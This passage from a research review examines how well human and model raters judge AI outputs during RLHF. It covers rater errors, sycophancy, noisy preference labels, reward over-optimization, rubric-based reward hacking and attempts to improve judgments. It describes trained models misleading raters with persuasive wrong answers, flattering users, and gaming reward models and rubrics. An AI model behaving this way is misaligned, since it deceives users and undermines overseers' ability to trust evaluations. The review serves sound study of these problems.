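The students likely made the same mistakes because they checked programs in the same way. Those in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. If two students try only small numbers, both will approve a program that fails only on large ones. Whether a program passed the two simplest official tests predicted their verdicts better (0.59) than whether it was correct did.

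#### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the story. The model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could only improve its arguments.

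Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas with the original model it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened stories alone do not explain the original result. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

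The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It casts less doubt on the measurements of the raters, who had the full passage and still approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it remains unclear how often people would approve a properly trained model's wrong answers, although such a model would give fewer of them.

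### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people prefer it to the truth. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, a model wrote one reply correcting it and another defending it. The researchers selected the defending reply from 4,096 attempts to make it as persuasive as possible. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of replies without looking anything up.

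Crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment mainly tests whether skilful arguments, rather than flattery, can fool people.

Errors in the answer key may also explain part of the effect of difficulty. Sharma and colleagues ranked a misconception as harder if Claude 2 thought it more likely to be true. Any true statement included by mistake would therefore tend to be ranked among the hardest, and a crowdworker who chose the reply marked false would be right. One researcher checked the model-written items with web search and GPT-4, but Sharma and colleagues warn that some may still be true. The two hardest of the eight levels include the claims that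 vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that attendance drops when lecturers provide recordings, both of which are at least arguable.

#### When agreement is appropriate

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. Raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views, other things being equal, and this was one of the most predictive of 23 features. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, and they were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

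Preferring an agreeable reply is not necessarily an error, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by having an LLM judge whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment used raters in five countries.

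| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The Anthropic data fit this fairly well. The Chatbot Arena data do not, because their largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where a good reply would disagree. People may find it harder to reward a correction of their own opinion than of someone else's.

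Experiments in which people discussed their own concerns support that explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to call its advice the most useful. Because these conversations had no answer key, the results show what people like but cannot establish that they misjudged anything.

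*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both accuracy and approval for versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers to factual questions, accuracy was 81.9% for a version told to be objective, 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and using it made their finished emails neither better nor worse.

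Participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. They never saw the factual questions, so they may have disliked the objective version's manner without preferring wrong answers. But a developer who chose a model by their ratings would still have rejected the most accurate one.

Models appear to learn to give in to objections late in training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. Versions trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. That further training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from preference labels, so raters are not the only possible cause.

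### Errors in answer keys

Answer keys usually come from people too. For Wen and colleagues' reading questions, the key came from three to five people who had no time limit. Errors in a key can make raters seem less accurate than they are. If 5% of a key for two-way choices is wrong, and a rater who is right 95% of the time makes mistakes independently of the key's errors, the rater will match the key only 90.5% of the time. If the rater and the people who made the key tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy will be too high instead.

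These errors matter more as the answers being tested improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. They first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. After the experts found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, the model proved to be right in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A later check found two more problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible.

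Older benchmarks have many more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review apparent mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of problems. On the three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 apparent mistakes to the model and the rest to the question, the answer key or the grading program. One program gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6·P/18.

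After reviewers corrected the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but almost all of the rise came from removing questions. The reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116, and the model had about 96 correct answers before and 91 after. On CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 questions and removed only one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

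For four of the six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They could therefore find errors in the answer key that lowered the model's score, but not errors that raised it. The same bias would arise if researchers rechecked a key only where trusted raters disagreed with it.

### From known answers to open-ended tasks

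Experiments with an answer key cannot directly measure how well people judge research plans or short stories. They do give some reason for concern about judgments of research plans, which contain factual claims and calculations like those that raters misjudged, as well as predictions that are harder to check. However, experts with a week to read a plan would have advantages that Wen and colleagues' raters lacked. Stories are different because enjoying confident prose is not an error.

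When open-ended work has no answer key, researchers can partly compensate by planting a known flaw in it, such as a budget that does not add up, and counting how many reviewers notice. This only tests whether reviewers catch flaws that the researchers can think of and insert.

Researchers can also detect bias without an answer key. Hosking and colleagues placed texts beside the wrong questions, which exposed a bias because the number of factual errors in a text doesn't depend on the question beside it. Researchers could similarly give one group of reviewers a cautiously worded research plan and another group a confident version with identical methods and claims. If the confident version received higher marks for its method, that would show that the wording had influenced reviewers, even if nobody knew what mark the method deserved. The test requires agreement about what should not affect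 the marks, so it suits research plans better than stories, where wording is part of what readers judge.

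## What unreliable labels do to trained models

When a rater mislabels a preference pair, the reward model learns from the mistake, and the language model then learns from the reward model. Ordinary preference data can't show how much damage this does, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Many experiments therefore replace people with a "gold" reward model, a large model whose scores are treated as correct. The researchers use it to label pairs of answers, reverse a known share of the labels and train a smaller model on the result. Other experiments treat the labels in an existing dataset as correct and reverse some of them.

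### Random flips

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and reply in conversations. They then measured how often the gold model scored the trained model's answers above those from before preference training.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% the training made it worse. The paper's headline figure, a loss of 30 points for 10 points of noise, therefore applies only when labels are already close to random. Independent raters who agree on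 63% of pairs have an error rate of about 25%, which is in the range where added errors do less harm.

The formula relating label errors to the number of labels needed predicts this shape. If Gao, Alon and Metzler used all 93,000 training entries for summaries, they had about 370,000 pairs. With 45% of the labels wrong, these were equivalent to about 3,700 correctly labelled pairs, which may be enough to learn something, but with 50% wrong, no number of labels is enough.

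The experiments tested three kinds of error: uniform flips, flips that were more likely between close answers, and random errors in each answer's score. None favoured a particular kind of bad answer, and all three did similar harm at the same error rate. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in gold score removed over half the data but improved the trained models, except after uniform flips, which are as common among those pairs as among close ones. A developer could not copy this filter exactly, because it used the gold model's scores.

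### Corrections for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's robust DPO corrects for a known flip rate e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

corrected loss = [(1 − e)·L(label as recorded) − e·L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

where L is the ordinary DPO penalty. If e is 0.25, this is 1.5 times the penalty for the recorded label minus 0.5 times the penalty for its reverse. Call the penalty A for the true label and B for the false one. Three quarters of the time the corrected loss is 1.5A − 0.5B, and one quarter of the time it is 1.5B − 0.5A. The average is exactly A, as if no label had been flipped, although the individual terms vary more.

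The developer has to know e, the share of labels that are wrong. The guide suggests that e is between 5% and 20% for most real data, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 39% for Anthropic's human-labelled chatbot data. That figure may include labels that reflect minority tastes as well as mistakes.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared several corrections on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 19,852 pairs with randomly flipped labels. A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means no loss relative to that model.

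| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, given the flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO do not need to know the flip rate. They reduce the influence of a label when the partly trained model strongly contradicts it. RW-DPO, which is Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each pair a weight w and models the probability of the recorded label as

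w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it.

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did better with some labels flipped than plain DPO did with none flipped, but probably not because they identified the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO corrected flipped and unflipped pairs equally and did just as well. Treating every label as slightly less certain may have helped, but label smoothing also does that, and it did worse than plain DPO.

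Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on detecting flipped labels. If a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, someone who sees only that label and knows the true gap between the two answers' scores will still misjudge whether it was flipped with probability at least 1 / (1 + exp(gap)). This minimum is 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three. It is higher for close answers because raters who report their choices correctly also pick the weaker of two close answers fairly often.

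### Systematic errors

RW-DPO assumes that the first round of training has learned roughly the right preferences. Systematic errors can make that assumption false. In simulations, Luo and colleagues represented a preference as a set of weights on an answer's features and measured the angle between the true weights and the learned ones. For plain DPO, the angle was about 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and 34 degrees when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in both cases. RW-DPO reduced the 34 degrees only to 32, and no other correction did better.

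In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested systematic flips on real text. They used a small statistical model to choose which labels to reverse, based on features of each pair of answers, such as their length. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small open model, after plain DPO on two datasets. Accuracy is how often the trained model ranked the better of two answers higher. The win rate is how often an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated the trained model's answer above the one from before preference training.

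| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels made preference training harmful, even though the model still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor guide to what a model will write. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance while the win rate hardly fell. Xu, Ye and colleagues attribute HH_Golden's sensitivity to flipped labels to how greatly its preferred and rejected answers differ in kind. Flipped labels also harmed larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 62.9% with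 20% of labels flipped and 56.1% with 40%.

Their own method, FA-DPO, estimates the chance that each pair's label was flipped and adjusts the training to match. With 40% of labels flipped, it kept Pythia-1B's accuracy at 70.8% on UltraFeedback and its win rate at 78.6% on HH_Golden. But the researchers flipped labels partly according to length and then gave the method length as a feature. A developer with real raters would have to guess which features mislead them.

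These flips also differ from the biases found in experiments with known answers. The flips reversed whatever preference a pair had, so the errors clustered in certain pairs without favouring one kind of answer. By contrast, a rater who always picks the more confident answer errs always in favour of the more confident answer, and only when the less confident one is better.

Some systematic errors do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a consistent shift in the rating scale barely changed the accuracy of reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, presumably because much of the shift cancels when two answers are compared. Random errors in 25% of the labels also lowered accuracy only slightly overall, though more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety.

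### How over-optimization happens

A reward model can mislead training even if every label is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the choices of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as correct and trained smaller reward models on them, without adding errors. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

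The process has four steps.

1. The reward model learns from a limited number of pairs, so it overrates some answers and underrates others.
2. Training favours high scores, which belong partly to good answers and partly to overrated ones. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any rise in the score is real. Quality still improves.
3. The language model begins to write answers unlike those in the labelled pairs, where the reward model is less reliable. If longer answers were usually better in those pairs, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.
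4. Further training raises the score and lowers quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more its probabilities for different answers have changed. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

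Here α describes the early improvement and β the growing damage. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the whole gain would be gone by d = 4.

Larger reward models and more labelled pairs reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of pairs helped, but making four passes over the same pairs did not.

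Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want is a further source of over-optimization, which their experiment leaves out.

### Over-optimization with unreliable labels

Optimization can make a slight shared bias more visible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which the raters' condition while they work raises the probability of choosing one of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of only 0.12 points. If half of all candidate answers have the favoured feature, and scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will have the feature about 60% of the time.

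In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the OpenAI experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the labels at random. They chose 25% because human raters often disagree on about that share of pairs. But if raters' errors are independent, that rate of disagreement means each rater is wrong on only about 15% of pairs.

Five reward models were trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with flipped labels. Averaging the five scores still led to over-optimization when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalizing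 disagreement also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

An ensemble of reward models helps when its members make different mistakes. Models trained on the same biased labels will probably share the bias, so their agreement would not reveal it.

The number of labels also limits how far training can safely go. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

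√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of labelled pairs and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 roughly doubles log M. By this rule the model can then move about twice as far before over-optimization sets in, but the gain rises by a factor of only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gains well, even when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. A good fit means that returns still diminished in the same way, but it doesn't measure how much the noise reduced quality.

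### Short stories and research plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied over-optimization on two open-ended tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and wrote plans for the best initial experiment. Stronger models stood in for human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 scored each story and commented on it in detail, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the same for each plan.

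Training directly on the expert model's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but required on the order of 100,000 graded samples. Ye and Benton defined these increases as 100% of the possible gain.

Ye and Benton then replaced the expert with a weak grader, a copy of the model being trained that followed the same grading instructions. The expert's scores for the trained model's work rose at first and then fell, usually within a few hundred training steps. At the peak, training with the weak grader had recovered 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans. Ye and Benton found the peak by consulting the expert at regular intervals. A developer with only the weak grader would have seen the grader's scores continue to rise.

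To do better, they collected new comments from the expert during training and used them to update the grader.

| Grader | Stories: gain recovered | Plans: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with a rubric | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on written feedback | 100% with 3 times fewer, or about 80% with up to 20 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

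The expert model wrote the rubrics after seeing examples of its own grading and the weak grader's. For plans, the rubrics were no better than the original instructions. For stories, nearly all the improvement came from the first round of rubrics. Scores from later rubrics were still sometimes positively correlated with the expert's, but training on those scores lowered quality.

The written comments were more useful than the scores. Fine-tuning the grader on scores alone led to over-optimization within 200 steps of every update. In the story task, comments alone worked as well as comments with scores.

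Using a model as the expert removes the human disagreement that makes these tasks difficult to supervise. Opus 4.1 was somewhat inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it graded the same story repeatedly, but it was still a single judge with one set of standards. Comments from the three psychiatrists described earlier would have given a grader conflicting guidance, and it is unclear what 100% of the possible gain would then mean.

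The expert model, Opus, also measured the gains, so full recovery means scoring as high with Opus as a model trained directly on its scores. The study did not test whether people liked the stories more or whether the plans led to better research. Human reviewers overrated AI-written research ideas before anyone carried them out, and a model judging plans that no one has carried out could do the same.

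### Rubrics and reference answers as rewards

Other developers replace overall preference judgments with narrower questions throughout training. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an LLM judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the result becomes the reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubric scores on open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

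Rubrics can reproduce the errors in preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one model to write a rubric for each request and another to apply it when comparing answers. Both are trained to make the final choice match the label on a preference pair. If raters favour confident answers, a rubric that rewards confidence will match more labels.

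A model can also over-optimize against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly on criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as completeness. A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric left out important ways for an answer to be bad. The judges were models, so the experiment does not establish which answers people would have chosen.

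Another approach is to give the judge a good answer to compare with. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, first tested 11 models as judges on five datasets with human labels. The models averaged 73.7% accuracy with the researchers' best instructions and no reference answer, and 79.1% with a reference written by GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. With a simpler prompt that included the reference but little guidance, they averaged only 74.0%.

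They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, first to imitate reference answers from DeepSeek-V3 and then with DPO, using each model as its own judge. Judging with references raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard over judging without them. People checked the accuracy of the judging method but not the quality of the trained models' answers, which both benchmarks score with LLM judges.

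Reference answers may help less as tasks become more open-ended. Shi and colleagues told the judge to discourage material that went beyond the reference. That makes sense for a factual question, but an excellent short story may have almost nothing in common with the reference story.

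## Trials of ways to make judgments more reliable

Developers would rely less on corrections in training if the labels were better. Hiring more raters averages out individual errors but not shared ones, and it is expensive. Researchers have therefore tried having raters discuss their judgments, keeping only the confident ones, asking narrower questions, and replacing raters with models.

### Discussion and confidence filtering

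*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested discussion and filtering as ways to make judgments of AI safety research proposals more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged them, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores and confidence ratings.

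To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, leaving out ties. Partners who merely persuaded each other to agree would not score higher, so false consensus like that of the grant panels described earlier would not raise measured agreement.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
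| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% for all solo judgments to 68% for those that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. It was 49%, no better than chance, for all judgments made after discussion, and 59% for solo judgments held with strong confidence. Averaging the two partners' solo scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion adds something beyond averaging.

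These samples are small. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The 42% for medium confidence is eight points below what random guessing would give, presumably by bad luck, and good luck of the same size would explain most of the rise from 59% to 68%. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that person's agreement with the others barely rose, from 59% to 62%. For the six researchers who supplied the other 28, agreement rose from about 52% to 75%.

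### Better judgment or easier pairs

The filter kept only about a fifth of the comparisons, so some of the rise in agreement must come from dropping hard cases. Agreement across all the researchers' judgments did not rise, which suggests that discussion didn't make them better judges in general. It may instead have taught them which of their judgments to trust, since someone who learns that they misread a proposal can lower their confidence as well as change the score.

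Better judgment by the people supplying the confident labels can explain at most 9 points of the 15-point rise in agreement. If two typical researchers agree on 53% of pairs, the formula linking agreement to accuracy implies that each picks the proposal most researchers would prefer at most 62% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then agree with a typical researcher on at most 62% of pairs. The confident labels agreed with those of researchers of any confidence on 68%. Unless the extra 6 points are luck, the typical researchers must have been more accurate on these pairs than on the rest, which means the pairs were easier.

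Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Agreement rose from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, though only 18 comparisons remained, and from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions, with 135 remaining. The Bradley-Terry model predicts such a rise, since pairs with larger gaps are easier to judge. But when researchers had weak or medium confidence, requiring a two-point gap made little difference. Agreement after discussion stayed between 45% and 56%, so a large gap in an unsure researcher's scores apparently meant very little.

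These filters left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the finished benchmark to 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Depending on which pairs were dropped to meet that limit, the estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%. By the same reasoning as before, better judgment explains at most 9 points of the 24-point difference between 53% and 77%.

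#### Why the same benchmark also has a figure of 83%

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different research questions, and often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore picked one outside researcher's score at random for each proposal and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. This adds noise because the worse proposal can win if a lenient researcher scored it and a harsh one scored the better proposal, even though both researchers judged well.

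The more usual method counts only pairs in which one outside researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. (This is separate from the earlier 83%, which came from 18 comparisons.) The higher figure is closer to what people normally mean by agreement between two raters, while the 77% covers 85 pairs, all except seven ties. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

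Baig and colleagues call the 77% an estimate of expert accuracy, but it measures how often other researchers agree with one confident colleague. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a high score on the benchmark depends partly on sharing that person's taste.

#### Causes of disagreement, and the cost

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

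| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what will work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
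| Other | 19% |

Conversation can quickly fix a misreading, a confusing passage or a gap in someone's knowledge of the literature, which together make up 32% of the total. It is less likely to settle what will work, which only an experiment can show, or how much novelty should count. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialties. But in the Norwegian grant data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, which is a reason for caution.

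The scoring took about 90 hours of researchers' time, including 36 hours of discussion. That is roughly an hour for each pair in the finished benchmark, which is manageable for benchmark makers because they can discard hard cases, but a funder has to decide on every proposal. A developer who trains a reward model only on the clear cases may also end up with a worse model, as Gooding and Mansoor found with summaries.

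### Narrower questions

Agreement can be almost perfect if each question is narrow enough. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as assessing which council buildings suit solar panels from maps and survey data. Each task has a rubric with an average of 71 pass/fail criteria, which state the value, tolerance or feature required in the finished work. Three experts independently graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria (Fleiss' kappa = 0.996).

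The professionals in *GDPval* agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only 70.8% of the time. The tasks and people differed, but the main difference is probably the question graders were asked. A grader for MKA usually has to find a number in a file and compare it with the number in the rubric. Singh and colleagues also concentrated the study on the more heavily weighted criteria, which they wanted to be substantive and factual, so agreement on the minor ones may be lower. Even so, 99.8% agreement is remarkably high. People agree less often about what object is in a photograph, and slips of attention alone would normally cause more disagreement.

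Rubrics shift work from grading to preparation. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result. For 200 tasks, that is 600 to 1,600 hours, not counting the review. The time is well spent if a developer will grade many answers to the same task, but not if each request arrives only once.

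#### Who chooses the criteria

The 99.8% comes from comparing people who applied the same rubric, so it does not show whether another expert would have written a similar one. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested this on a small scale. They built a benchmark from business-school cases, which ask students to analyse a company's situation and recommend what to do. For ten answers written by models, three people who had graded in business schools each wrote a checklist and used it to grade the answer.

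The checklists averaged 10.7 items, and two people's checklists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. All three graders had the instructor's solution, yet they disagreed about what an answer must contain.

Length is a crude measure of how much two checklists differ. Two people can each write eleven items with little in common, or one can cover in six items what the other covers in twelve. The scores are better evidence, though they also reflect any mistakes in applying the checklists.

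The choice of criteria alone can produce large gaps in scores. Suppose that twelve criteria are reasonable for a question, and an answer meets eight of them. One author lists ten, including all eight that the answer meets, and scores it 80%. Another lists eight, of which the answer meets four, and scores it 50%. Neither has made a grading error. Graders who all used the same list could agree perfectly, on 80% with the first list or 50% with the second.

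A rubric can thus turn disagreement about answers into disagreement about criteria, and the statistics no longer show that disagreement once a project adopts a single author's list. Patel and colleagues found that graders were quite tolerant of other lists. Graders who compared their own checklist with an automatically generated one judged the two closely aligned, or different but still valid, in 96% of cases.

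Moving disagreement from grading to rubric writing is still useful, because experts can debate the rubric once, before anyone grades, and readers can see what they decided. To measure how much scores still depend on who wrote the rubric, a developer could have two experts write rubrics separately, have the same graders apply both, and compare the scores.

A list also leaves out whatever its author did not think of. Patel and colleagues note that their rubrics do not penalise false or irrelevant material outside the criteria.

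### Testing an LLM judge

LLM judges are much cheaper than experts, and on criteria as narrow as MKA's they are nearly as consistent as humans. Singh and colleagues' automatic grader matched the experts' verdicts 96.2% of the time. It was somewhat lenient, passing 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed.

Other kinds of judgment often have no answer key, so a developer needs a way to decide whether a model is an adequate substitute. Omar and colleagues, whose agreement figures for 20 datasets appeared earlier, developed the AltRA-Test for this purpose.

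1. Draw a random sample of items, with three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's label.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Repeat this with many new samples. The model passes if, in at least 95% of them, the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a set margin below the human one.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

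margin = 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

For SummEval, a dataset of summary ratings, human alpha is 0.60, so the margin is 0.04 and a mixed panel's alpha must stay above about 0.56. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, the panel's alpha was 0.54, so the model failed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models. With their default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35.3%. Counting each judge's best result from up to five prompting methods raised this to 47.3%, though choosing the best of several attempts on the same data slightly inflates the pass rate. Results depended heavily on the dataset, with every judge passing on restaurant star ratings and none passing on persuasiveness or hate speech severity. None passed on the Loneliness dataset either, but its ratings may not be independent of one another, in which case no outside judge could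 match them.

One dataset, made up of photographs of objects, had known answers against which the test could be checked. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person on these photographs, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. The test needs only about 100 items, or 300 human labels, which is little compared with the labelling it might replace.

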